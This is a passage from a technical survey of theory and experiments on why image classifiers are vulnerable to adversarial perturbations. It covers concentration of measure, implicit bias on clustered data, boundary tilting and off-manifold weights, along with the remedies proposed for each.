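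Shafahi and colleagues studied whether higher resolution makes images easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, which multiplies the dimension by b² and all distances by b. They proved that the ℓ2 step needed to fool the best possible classifier also grows by a factor of exactly b, so the extra dimensions alone make no difference. Networks with ordinary training were still much easier to fool at higher resolution, but for networks trained on adversarial examples, the required step grew in line with the theorem.

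Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56×56 with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same dimension (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable. They suggest that photographs are more spread out than digits and therefore have a lower U. This is plausible, but the test compared particular networks, and training on a harder task may also leave a network further from the best possible classifier.

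U is infinite for data on a low-dimensional manifold. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies in principle if one first adds a little random noise to every image, so that the class fills some volume. But noise of up to 8/255 in each value turns a single image into a small cube with sides of 16/255. For a density that high, the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 52, and the diagonal of the whole input cube is only 55.4. Spreading the class along 20 dimensions as well would barely change this.

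### Classifiers with errors, and generated images

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses a stricter definition of an adversarial example, in which the classifier must mislabel the perturbed point. A perfect classifier then has no adversarial examples, so the paper's theorem applies only to classifiers that already make some errors. However, it covers every data distribution with concentration of measure.

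Let α(b) be the largest share of the probability that can lie more than b away from a set holding at least half of it. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Suppose this were false, so that the inputs more than b₁ from every error held at least half of the probability. Then at most a share α(b₁) of all inputs could lie more than b₁ from that set. The errors make up more than that share, so at least one error would lie within b₁ of an input in the set, which is a contradiction. Because more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error, all but at most a share α(b₂) lie within b₁ + b₂ of one.

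Suppose, for example, that the n = 3,072 values of an image vary independently, and that distance is the number of values changed. By a theorem of Talagrand, changing at most b values is enough to reach an error from all but a fraction exp(−b²/n)/μ of inputs, where μ is the error rate. If the error rate is 1%, changing 169 values is enough for 99% of inputs. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that for such distributions, an attacker can find these errors in time polynomial in the dimension, provided the error rate isn't negligible.

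Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether real images have the concentration their theorem requires. Pal and colleagues point out that people have a nonzero error rate, since they sometimes misread a badly written digit, yet are very robust to small changes.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) apply concentration of measure to the process that produces the images. They assume that a smooth generative model turns a random Gaussian vector, called the latent vector, into an image. According to the summary of their argument in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), no classifier can withstand changes to the latent vector with an ℓ2 size of order 1.

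With 100 latent values, for instance, two random latent vectors are about 14 apart. If a classifier gives a class at most half the probability, at least 97.7% of latent vectors lie within 2 of a vector that leads to a different prediction. If, in addition, a latent step of length 1 changes the image by at most L, then changing nearly any image by at most 2L is enough to reach a different prediction.

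This result applies to data with no volume. The images lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a space of 3,072, so U is infinite, and the step runs along the surface. The guarantee weakens as L grows, so it is strong only if the classes blend into one another gradually. If the model generates two classes a distance D apart with few images in between, a short latent step has to change the image by about D, which makes L large.

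Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, also measures vulnerability on the data manifold, as the share of the manifold from which an allowed change of a given size reaches the boundary. Because the measurement is made on the manifold, an infinite density in the surrounding space causes no difficulty. Huang treats whether a boundary is nearby separately from whether a particular attack reaches it. The theory provides general definitions and laws for how the vulnerable share grows, but the details must come from specific learning problems.

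### Localized and well-separated classes

Pal and colleagues asked which data distributions allow a robust classifier. They place the data in a ball of radius 1 and assume that no step of size ε takes an example out of the ball. Suppose a classifier makes errors within distance ε of at most a fraction δ of the examples. They prove that at least one class must then be localized, meaning that all but a fraction δ of it lies in a volume of at most C·e^(−εn), where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume that the classifier assigns to the class.

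The proof compares two volumes. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to a class, and let the core be the part of A that lies at least ε from its edge. For at least one class, all but a share δ of the examples lie in the core. Balls of radius ε around all the core's points still fit inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a minimum volume for such an expanded set:

vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ vol(core)^(1/n) + ε·vol(unit ball)^(1/n).

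Since A is part of the unit ball, the last term is at least ε·vol(A)^(1/n). Rearranging gives

vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)^n·vol(A) ≤ e^(−εn)·vol(A).

For ε = 0.05 and 3,072 dimensions, the core has less than 10^(−66) of the volume of the region around it.

The theorem is weaker than this number suggests. The assumption that no step leaves the ball already confines all the data to a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)^n of the full volume. Every distribution that meets the assumption is therefore localized if C is the volume of the whole ball. The proof also shows that the core is this small relative to the class's own region, but this is a meaningful restriction only if that region is much smaller than the ball. Pal and colleagues make a related point with a dataset of 95% dogs and 5% cats, where a classifier that always outputs "dog" is very robust even if the data is only slightly localized.

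Localization alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes may occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on separation. Suppose that all but a share δ of each class k lies in a set S_k, and that at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier withstands steps of size ε on all but a share δ + γ of the examples. It assigns class k to every point within ε of S_k, except those also within ε of another class's set. The condition uses 2ε because the other class's region extends ε beyond its set and the attacker can move another ε.

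The construction uses the distance between the sets, not their volume. But in a high-dimensional cube, sets that are far apart cannot be large. By the cube inequality, two sets of equal volume that are 3.48 apart (twice 1.74) can each fill at most about 6.5 millionths of the cube. The separation that makes a robust classifier possible therefore also makes the sets small, but small volume alone does not produce robustness.

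An example on the unit sphere shows how the earlier limits can fail to apply to a class. Class 1 lies within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the north pole, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. If class 1 were spread evenly over its polar cap, nearly all of it would be near the cap's edge, where most of the area lies. Pal and colleagues instead choose a density that makes the angle between a random example and the pole equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.1. This density is infinite at the pole, so Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for spheres guarantees nothing about class 1.

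The classifier draws its boundary around the cap. A step of 0.01 can then move only 10% of class 1 across the boundary, but a step of 0.1 can reach it from every point of class 1. Nearly all of class 2 lies near the equator, so almost none of it is vulnerable until the step is close to a quarter of the way around the sphere. The classifier is more robust if the two classes are densest at opposite poles and the boundary runs along the equator. If the angles in a class are evenly distributed between its pole and the equator, a step of 0.1 crosses the boundary from only about 6% of its examples.

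### A classifier for data near linear subspaces

Pal and colleagues construct a usable classifier for one kind of separated data. They assume that each class lies near its own linear subspace, a flat surface of low dimension through the origin. These subspaces all meet at the origin and may meet elsewhere, but most of the data is still well separated if few examples lie in the intersection.

The classifier approximates a new image by a weighted sum of training images, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. It then takes a majority vote among the training images that the solution selects. Selecting these images is equivalent to finding the point nearest to the rescaled image on a many-sided solid whose faces correspond to sets of training images. All inputs whose nearest point lies on the same face lead to the same selection and get the same label. These inputs form a flat-sided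 region that extends outwards from the face without limit, so an attacker can make very large changes within it without affecting the prediction.

Pal and colleagues compared these regions on MNIST with randomized smoothing, a standard method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If a share p of the copies gets the winning label, no perturbation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the vote. The same formula estimated the distance to the nearest error for a flat boundary, but for a smoothed classifier it is a guarantee that holds whatever the boundary's shape.

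The researchers scaled every digit to length 1 and trained the subspace classifier on 10,000 images. Its accuracy was about 97%. At a step size of about 0.06, smoothing could guarantee a correct answer for fewer than 10% of digits. The researchers then attacked the smoothed classifier using only changes inside the subspace classifier's guaranteed regions, where that classifier's predictions cannot change. The smoothed classifier's accuracy fell below 10% at a step size of about 0.4.

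This comparison favours the subspace classifier because the attacker had to stay inside its guaranteed regions. A separate attack without that restriction fooled the classifier with small changes to digits. The two methods also protect against different changes, and the subspace classifier gives no guarantee for some that smoothing can withstand. The comparison used only 100 test digits, and each prediction took about 12 seconds on one processor. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may not lie near linear subspaces.

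For separated classes in general, their theorem proves that a robust classifier exists but does not show how to find it, because the construction needs the sets S_k and a learner has only examples from them. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* describes a task in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one requires on the order of at least √d examples, where d is the dimension. That is still a modest number, and the paper proposes computational difficulty as another possible obstacle.

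### Random weights instead of random data

Concentration of measure can also make a network vulnerable when the data is a single fixed image. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, Daniely (2025) assumes nothing about the data distribution and takes the randomness from the network's weights. The input has one vector of d values for each position, and a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. In the simplest version of the theorem, the first layer has random weights with no preferred direction, and the activation functions (the operations applied to each layer's weighted sums) are odd, meaning that negating their input negates their output.

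The proof applies the same rotation to the vectors at all positions and sorts the rotations by the sign of the network's output. If d is even, negating the whole input is itself a rotation, and it reverses the sign of the output, so equal shares of the rotations give positive and negative outputs. The set of rotations also has concentration of measure, so nearly every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign. Since the random first layer favours no orientation, the original input is as typical as any rotated copy, and a small change to it is very likely to flip its classification.

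For a fully connected network, which treats the whole input as one vector, the change needed to flip the output is at most of order 1/√d of the input's length. With 3,072 values, the theorem guarantees with at least 91% probability that a step of 18% of the input's length is enough. A random image in the cube has a length of about 32, so this step is 5.8, more than three times 1.74. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the distance scales with the dimension than for estimating the distance itself. It also doesn't give a method for finding this step, although earlier work on fully connected networks showed that a single gradient step can find adversarial examples.

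Daniely proves a similar result for convolutional networks of fixed depth with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. But for these networks, d is the number of values at each position. A colour image has only three values per position, far too few for the bound to guarantee anything about the raw pixels.

The theorem holds for any fixed input, so it applies even when the data are clustered. However, it describes networks before training. Vulnerability caused by random initial weights could survive training, as the initial weight on y did in the example with two classifiers in the plane.

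## Proofs and experiments on networks trained on clustered data

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes are well separated, but the implicit bias of training can still lead to a fragile one. Several research groups have found that, for networks with one hidden layer and data in well-separated clusters, this bias leads to networks that classify new examples correctly but are fooled by a small, deliberately chosen change to the input.

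### Small weights and wide margins

Each hidden unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU activation, which turns negative results into zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, and the sign of this sum gives the class. Most of the proofs replace gradient descent with gradient flow, an idealised version with infinitely small steps.

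Theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe the implicit bias of gradient flow for such networks. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, further training with the usual loss functions makes the weights grow without limit, but the proportions between them converge. They approach the proportions of a stationary point of a minimisation problem, which is to make the sum of squared weights as small as possible while every training example gets an output of at least 1 on the correct side. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the true minimum.

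For a linear classifier, small weights mean a wide margin. If an example has an output of 1 and the weights have length L, the boundary is 1/L away. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that a hidden layer can reverse this relationship. Their example has d training points in d dimensions, with half of the points in each class. Point i has √d in position i and zeros elsewhere. With d = 3,072, any two points are 78.4 apart.

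One network that fits this data has a hidden unit for each point, which computes 2x_i/√d − 1 and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Unit i outputs 1 at its own point and stays at zero until x_i exceeds √d/2 ≈ 27.7, so no step shorter than 27.7 can change the class. A second network halves the weights and removes the biases, so that each unit computes x_i/√d. It gives the same outputs on all the training points, but each unit now becomes active as soon as x_i exceeds zero. Adding 0.072 to each of the 1,536 values that belong to the other class, a step of length only 2.83, changes the output from 1 to −1.

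Vardi and colleagues proved that every stationary point has this weakness if the training points are nearly orthogonal (almost at right angles to each other) and there are not too many of them. For random points on a sphere, the proof allows only about √d points, where d is the number of dimensions. But in experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions, they trained on as many as d^1.5 points, about 32,000, and a single small step still changed the predicted class of almost all of them. Networks with 100 hidden units were about as fragile as networks with 8,000.

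### Gaussian clusters

The theorem for single points covers only the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to new examples and larger training sets by replacing the points with clusters. The data comes from k Gaussian clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, so they lie about √(2d) apart. Within a cluster, each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of at most 1. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and each class has a substantial share of the clusters.

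For data with k clusters in d dimensions, if the training set has at least k·(ln d)² examples, then with high probability every stationary point is a network that classifies nearly all new examples correctly, even if the network has far more weights than there are training examples. But a step of order √(d/k) changes its prediction for nearly every input. Frei and colleagues also construct a network of the same type that withstands steps of length √d/8. With four times as many clusters, the step that changes the trained network's predictions is about half as long, but the constructed network is still guaranteed to withstand steps of the same length as before.

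The attacker adds up the centres of the positive clusters and subtracts the centres of the negative ones, then moves a positive example against the resulting direction or a negative example along it. The same step works for nearly all inputs of a class and for every network that gradient flow could reach on this data, whatever its width or initial weights. Szegedy and colleagues had found that adversarial examples for one network often fool another, and in this setting the data alone explains why.

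The proof depends on how many clusters affect the output near an example. The constructed network has one unit per cluster, with a bias so negative that the unit responds only to its own cluster. Only one unit is active near any example, so the output changes slowly in every direction. A linear classifier whose weights are the positive centres minus the negative centres, divided by d, also outputs about 1 or −1 on every cluster, but its weights have length √(k/d), so a step of √(d/k) is enough to bring the output to zero. Frei and colleagues show that the trained networks resemble the linear classifier. At a stationary point, the weights of each hidden unit are a weighted sum of training examples. Together, the positive units must contain a large component of every positive cluster, and the negative units of every negative cluster. A step in the direction of the positive centres minus the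 negative centres therefore changes all k contributions at once.

A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the label of the closest training example, does not have this weakness. Suppose σ = 1/√d, so that examples lie about 1 from their cluster centres. In 3,072 dimensions, examples from the same cluster are about 1.4 apart, and examples from different clusters are about 78 apart. An attacker has to move the input roughly halfway to another cluster to change the class of its nearest neighbour. Small shifts along k directions hardly affect these distances, so they don't change the label.

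The theorem's conditions are restrictive. With σ = 1/√d and exactly orthogonal centres, they allow at most nine clusters in 3,072 dimensions. With σ = 1, even ten clusters would need about 50 million dimensions. The conditions also imply that a flat boundary can separate the classes. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, including cases where no flat boundary can separate the classes.

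### An example with 100 clusters

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study almost the same data on a smaller scale. Their cluster centres are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, in 3,072 dimensions. We can rotate the axes so that the centre of cluster k is 1 on axis k and 0 on the others. Any two centres are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Let the examples lie about 0.1 from their centres in random directions.

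Min and Vidal conjectured that training leads to a network with effectively two hidden units, one for the average direction of each class. The first adds up coordinates 1 to 50, the second adds up coordinates 51 to 100, and the larger total determines the class. At the centre of cluster 1, the totals are 1 and 0. An attacker now lowers each of the first 50 coordinates by 0.011 and raises each of the next 50 by 0.011. This step has a length of √100 × 0.011 = 0.11. The totals become

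1 − 50 × 0.011 = 0.45 and 50 × 0.011 = 0.55,

so the network gives the wrong class. With shifts of exactly 0.01, a step of length 0.1, the totals would be tied at 0.5.

The altered point is still close to its own cluster. Its first coordinate is 0.989, and none of the others is above 0.011. It lies 0.11 from its own centre and 1.40 from the nearest centre of the other class. For a typical example, the step increases the distance from the centre from about 0.10 to 0.15, which takes the example out of the thin shell that contains the cluster. But leaving the shell does not cause the error. A random step of the same length takes the example just as far out, yet it typically changes the difference between the two totals by only 0.02, compared with 1.1 for the chosen step.

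The network is vulnerable because it separates the classes along a single direction, which is the direction of the attack. Along it, all the examples of one class are near 0.1 and all those of the other are near −0.1, so the classes are only 0.2 apart, although their clusters are 1.41 apart. The network's boundary lies halfway between the classes. The attack combines 100 directions in which the data varies, whereas the second classifier in the plane had a large weight in a direction in which the data doesn't vary.

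A classifier that picks the nearest centre can withstand much larger steps. The shortest successful attack on it lowers the first coordinate to 0.5 and raises one coordinate of the other class to 0.5. This step has length √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, half the distance between two centres.

To reach this distance, a network with one ReLU unit per cluster also needs some way to filter out small values, such as the negative biases in the network that Frei and colleagues constructed. Without a bias, each unit passes on even a tiny positive coordinate, so small increases in the 50 coordinates of the other class add up, and the network fails at a distance of 1/√51 ≈ 0.14.

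### A modified activation function

Min and Vidal suppress small values by changing the activation function. They raise each unit's ReLU output to a power p and divide the result by the length of the unit's weight vector raised to the power p − 1. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the usual output by the cosine of the angle between the input and the weight vector, raised to the power p − 1. With p = 3 and one unit per cluster, the 50 shifts of 0.011 contribute 50 × 0.011³, less than 0.0001 in total, while the input's own cluster contributes 0.989³ ≈ 0.97. They proved that, for any p of at least 2, this network withstands steps of nearly 0.71 on almost all examples if the clusters are narrow enough.

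The sum of squared weights indicates why the activation function affects training so much. The table gives the smallest sum that lets each network output 1 or −1 at all 100 centres, and the length of the shortest step that changes its prediction at a centre. In the network with biases, each unit computes 2x_k − 1.

| Network | Smallest sum of squared weights | Shortest successful step |
|---|---|---|
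| Two averaging units, ReLU | 28 | 0.10 |
| One unit per cluster, ReLU, no bias | 200 | 0.14 |
| One unit per cluster, ReLU, with bias | 447 | 0.71 |
| Two averaging units, p = 3 | 1,414 | 0.10 |
| One unit per cluster, p = 3 | 200 | 0.71 |

The fragile network has by far the smallest weights with ordinary ReLU units, but the robust network does when p = 3. At p = 2, the two kinds of network have weights of the same size. Gradient flow doesn't always find the smallest weights, so this comparison is only a guide to which kind of network training will produce.

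Min and Vidal's own explanation concerns the start of training. If the initial weights are tiny, the units turn towards certain directions before they grow. An ordinary ReLU unit that contributes to the positive class is pulled equally by every positive cluster that activates it, so it turns towards their average. With p = 3, the pull is proportional to the square of the cosine between the unit and the cluster centre. If a unit has cosines of 0.3 and 0.2 with two centres, the first pulls 2.25 times as strongly as the second, and its advantage grows as the unit turns towards it.

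As of 2024, Min and Vidal had proved only part of this account. They proved how robust the two idealised networks are. For training data consisting only of the exact cluster centres, they also proved that early training keeps an ordinary unit near the average direction once it is there, and that this does not hold when p is at least 3. They conjectured that full training ends at these networks. This agreed with an experiment on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, using a network with 2,000 hidden units and initial weights of around 10^(−7).

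In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) then proved the conjecture for p greater than 2. They also showed that no classifier can withstand steps of √2/2 ≈ 0.71 on this data, so the trained network is nearly as robust as possible. The classifier with the fewest errors on unaltered examples is almost exactly the nearest-centre rule, which is also nearly optimal against attacks, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict here.

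The 2025 proof uses squared error as its loss function, whereas classifiers normally use logistic loss. It also requires every hidden unit to start clearly closer to one centre than to the others, which ordinary random weights in a high-dimensional space do not satisfy. The initial weights must shrink in proportion to α^(8K), where α is the typical distance of an example from its centre and K is the number of clusters. With α = 0.1 and 100 clusters, that is about 10^(−800), far smaller than standard computer arithmetic can represent. In experiments, networks that started from ordinary random weights still became robust, so these conditions probably reflect the method of proof more than how training works.

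Min and Vidal (2024) also experimented with real images, training networks with 500 hidden units to tell even from odd MNIST digits, so that each class contained five digits as natural clusters. Higher values of p made the networks more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate on unaltered digits. However, the hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the improvement must have come from something other than the mechanism in the theory. Min and Vidal suspect that it came from the greater variety of patterns among the units. The modified activation also helped when networks classified photographs of objects, grouped into ten arbitrary classes, using features from a network already trained on ImageNet.

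### Feature averaging and finer labels

The other half of the conjecture concerns ordinary ReLU networks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved it for a network with fixed output weights. They analysed gradient descent with finite steps, so their result doesn't depend on unlimited training. After enough steps, the weights of every positive unit are close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and the same is true of the negative units and negative centres. The network is then almost perfectly accurate on new examples, but its robust accuracy is almost zero for perturbations of order √(d/k).

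The proof assumes small initial weights, a small learning rate and a dimension of at least order k^10, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is about ten billion. Li and colleagues found the same averaging in experiments under much milder conditions. With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples, each hidden unit aligned about equally with all five centres of its class after 100 training steps. This also happened with 50,000 examples, and with centres of unequal lengths. A larger learning rate or larger initial weights prevented it, so it is harder to know how common pure averaging is in ordinary training.

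Li and colleagues proposed a remedy that keeps the ReLU activation. They trained the network to predict which cluster an example belongs to, then added up the cluster probabilities within each class. They proved that, under the same conditions, the hidden units learn separate clusters and the resulting two-class classifier withstands steps of order √d, the best possible order.

Cluster labels alone do not guarantee a robust network. Li and colleagues describe a network in which the output for each cluster responds to that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. On the scale of the 100-cluster example, an input at a cluster's centre produces an output of 2 for that cluster, 1 for each other cluster in its class and 0 for each cluster in the other class. This network labels every cluster correctly but is as fragile as the averaging network. Training avoids it because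 the implicit bias of training favours the robust solution in this case.

On the artificial data, the formulas give a critical step of √(3,072/10) ≈ 17.5 for averaging and about 39 for a nearest-centre rule. As expected, the two-label network was less robust than the ten-label one. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked examples, worked best with attacks of length 40, close to half the distance between centres. It also made the hidden units more specialised, though less than cluster labels did, and the resulting network was slightly less robust than the ten-label one.

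For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues merged the first five classes into one and the last five into another. They retrained only the last two layers of a network that had already learned the ten original classes. The new hidden units averaged the five original classes within each merged class when trained with two labels, but kept all ten classes separate when trained with ten. Since the rest of the network had already learned to separate the ten classes, this tested averaging only in the final layers.

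They also trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network, from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on even and odd MNIST digits. On both datasets, the networks trained with ten labels kept a higher robust accuracy than those trained with two as the attacks grew. Feature averaging predicts this, but ten labels also carry more information about each image, which could improve robustness in other ways.

### Training time and depth

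Some of these theorems describe the limit of unlimited training, so even when the implicit bias favours a robust network, real training may stop long before reaching it. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) examines this delay in a network with two hidden units trained on two points, at −1 and 1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves the boundary there, but for almost every choice of initial weights, the remaining distance after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. Halving the distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, so a boundary that is 0.1 away from 0 after a million steps will still be about 0.05 away after a trillion.

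The limit theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky also covers deep networks if multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Many modern networks lack this property, for example those with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the theorem to many such networks. Extending the argument of Frei and colleagues to these networks would also require showing that the stationary points are fragile on clustered data, and the existing proof of that applies only to networks with a single hidden layer.

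Experiments suggest that adding layers alone does not make a network robust. Min and Vidal (2025) trained several classifiers on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, 12 in one class and 8 in the other. A four-layer ReLU network did not become robust, and neither did a two-layer ReLU network, a network with the tanh activation function or a linear classifier. The two-layer network with p = 3 came close to the best possible robustness on the same data.

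## Experiments on steps that lead away from the data

The attacks on clustered data moved inputs along directions in which the data varies. Images also have thousands of directions in which they hardly vary. How could training leave a network with large weights in these directions, as the second classifier in the plane had? Do attacks on real networks exploit them?

### Boundary tilting

The boundary between two classes also extends beyond the data, where no training example constrains it. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue that adversarial examples exist when this boundary tilts so far that it lies close to the data.

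Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, illustrate the idea with images that depend on only two numbers, so each image is a point in a plane. Both classes lie on a single line in this plane, and any straight boundary that crosses the line between them separates them perfectly, whatever its angle. If the boundary leans by an angle θ from the perpendicular, an image on the line at distance 1 from the crossing point is only cos θ from the boundary. This distance is 1 for a perpendicular boundary and 0.09 for one that leans by 85 degrees. The image's reflection across the boundary is assigned to the opposite class with equal confidence. With the perpendicular boundary, the reflection is 2 away from the original image and lies on the data line, among or near the examples of the other class. With the 85-degree lean, it is 0.17 away and lies off the line.

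Tanay and Griffin suspect that boundaries lean because training overfits noisy examples. Suppose one training example lies off the line, on the wrong side of the upright boundary. Leaning the boundary can put this example on the correct side without changing the classification of anything on the line. L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of squared weights, works against this. A linear classifier's output for an example is L·d, where L is the length of the weight vector and d is the example's signed distance from the boundary. If L is large, the usual loss functions are close to zero for nearly all correctly classified examples, so training concentrates on the few that are wrong. If L is small, every example contributes to the loss in proportion to its distance, so training maximises the average distance. For two classes of equal size, this average is

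½·D·cos θ,

where D is the distance between the class averages and θ is the angle between the weight vector and the line that joins them. Strong regularisation therefore pushes θ towards zero, which gives the boundary of a nearest-centroid classifier.

With more dimensions, a boundary can lean a long way at almost no cost in accuracy. If the data follows a bell curve with variance v in one direction and v_z in the direction of the lean, increasing the lean from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the predictions for a share

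(1/π)·[arctan(√(v_z/v)·tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v)·tan θ₁)]

of the examples. In Tanay and Griffin's example, v_z is a millionth of v, and a change from 9 to 81 degrees alters 0.2% of the predictions. If the lean is perpendicular to the line between the class averages, the average distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of its former value.

Tanay and Griffin tested this on artificial images of 100 × 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, ignored the left half and gave every pixel on the right the same weight. An attacker had to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, so the classifier had no adversarial examples. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. With regularisation, the weight vector stayed within 3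 degrees of the line between the class averages. Without it, the classifier fitted all 500 noise images, and the angle grew to 87 degrees. By the formula above, the average distance to the boundary dropped from about 34 to 1.6. The perturbations became barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks.

Handwritten 3s and 7s gave similar results. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation, the angle rose from 4 to 83 degrees. The error rate on new digits was lowest at an intermediate setting. With weaker regularisation than that, the boundary tilted mainly along directions in which the digits vary little. It never tilted along directions with no variation, because that would not have helped fit any example.

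Preprocessing can make the effect extreme. Whitening rescales data so that it varies equally in all directions. In one test, rounding errors had left tiny variations in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified them. The resulting classifier had an error rate of only 1.5% on new digits, but changes of about 10^(−18) altered its predictions, and random changes could alter them too.

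These experiments show that overfitting can produce adversarial examples in linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin could only conjecture that the same applies to deep networks. In their 2018 test, a small network for handwritten digits had a lower test error when trained with strong regularisation than with weak regularisation (1.2% against 1.6%). Fooling the strongly regularised network also took larger and more meaningful changes to the image. But regularisation helped less in deeper networks on harder data.

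### Weights that training leaves unchanged

Random initial weights can explain a large weight in a direction where the data has no variation, which overfitting cannot. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) study data that lies exactly on a flat subspace and train only the first layer. Training then leaves the part of a hidden unit's weights perpendicular to the subspace at its random initial value, like the weight on y in the plane.

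With the usual initialisation in d dimensions, each weight has variance 1/d. If the subspace has codimension ℓ, the perpendicular part of a unit's weights has a squared length of about ℓ/d. For a subspace of 20 dimensions in 3,072, that is 99% of the initial total. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the slope of the output perpendicular to the subspace is at least

√(kℓ/(2md)),

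where k of the m hidden units are active. If half of them are, the slope is at least 0.5. An output of 5 would then fall to zero within a step of 10 if the network stayed linear over that distance. Inputs in this setting typically have a length of √3,072 ≈ 55.

A steep slope at one point does not guarantee that a step will change the prediction, so Melamed and colleagues also construct one that does. If the network predicts the positive class, the attacker adds up the perpendicular parts of the weights of all units that contribute to the negative class and subtracts those of the units that contribute to the positive class. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so a step in this direction raises the input to each negative unit and lowers the input to each positive one. The same direction works for every input in the subspace that the network classifies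 as positive, and the reverse direction works for inputs of the other class.

The proof needs a codimension much larger than the number of hidden units, so a codimension of 3,052 allows only about eight units. If a quarter of the units are active and contribute to the opposite class, the guaranteed step can be as long as 45 times the output. For an output of 5, it could be four times as long as the input. The theorem is useful because of how the step scales with d. For inputs near the margin, the output grows only as a power of log d, while the length of the input grows as √d, so the step becomes short relative to the input when d is very large.

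Melamed and colleagues propose two ways to shrink the perpendicular weights, which training otherwise leaves unchanged. The first is to start with smaller weights. In 3,072 dimensions, starting with weights about 78 times smaller than usual keeps the perpendicular slope to at most 0.018. The second is L2 regularisation, which multiplies the perpendicular weights by a constant slightly below 1 at every training step. If each step removes 0.01% of a weight, shrinking it 78-fold takes about 44,000 steps.

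The experiments tested the first remedy on three-layer networks, using points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights moved the boundary further away in the perpendicular directions and made unrestricted attacks harder, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. This is good evidence that leftover initial weights caused the perpendicular vulnerability on this data, since changing only their size changed the result.

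Photographs do not lie exactly on a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The other 5% is spread over 2,856 directions, and training does change the weights there. A boundary can also tilt through overfitting only if the data has weak variation of this kind. A curved data manifold can have few dimensions and still extend into every direction, which would leave no weights entirely untrained. Melamed and colleagues list curved manifolds as an open problem.

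### The gap between the two dimensions

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object that this effect disappears if training continues forever. The part of each hidden unit's weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its size while the rest grows, so its share of the weights shrinks to zero. In the limit, the weights are proportional to a weighted sum of training examples, which has no perpendicular component. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that the initial weights still matter in practice, because real training always stops.

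They propose a cause that would remain in the limit. In their model, the data consists of k nearly orthogonal clusters, each on its own flat d-dimensional surface. A random offset shifts each surface away from the others in the remaining g directions, where g is the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension d. The offsets help distinguish the clusters, so training builds them into the weights. An attacker can subtract the offsets of one class and add those of the other, much as the attack on averaged clusters did with the cluster centres.

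If both classes have a similar share of the clusters, the off-manifold step needed has an ℓ2 size of at most order

d/√(k·g·τ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the offset in each direction. Since τ√g is the typical length of an offset, the bound does not depend on the number of extra dimensions if that length is fixed. On-manifold attacks need a step of at most order √(d/k). The two bounds are of the same order for offsets of length √d, and the on-manifold bound is the smaller one for shorter offsets. Judged by ℓ2 size, then, the theorem gives no reason to expect attackers to prefer leaving the manifold.

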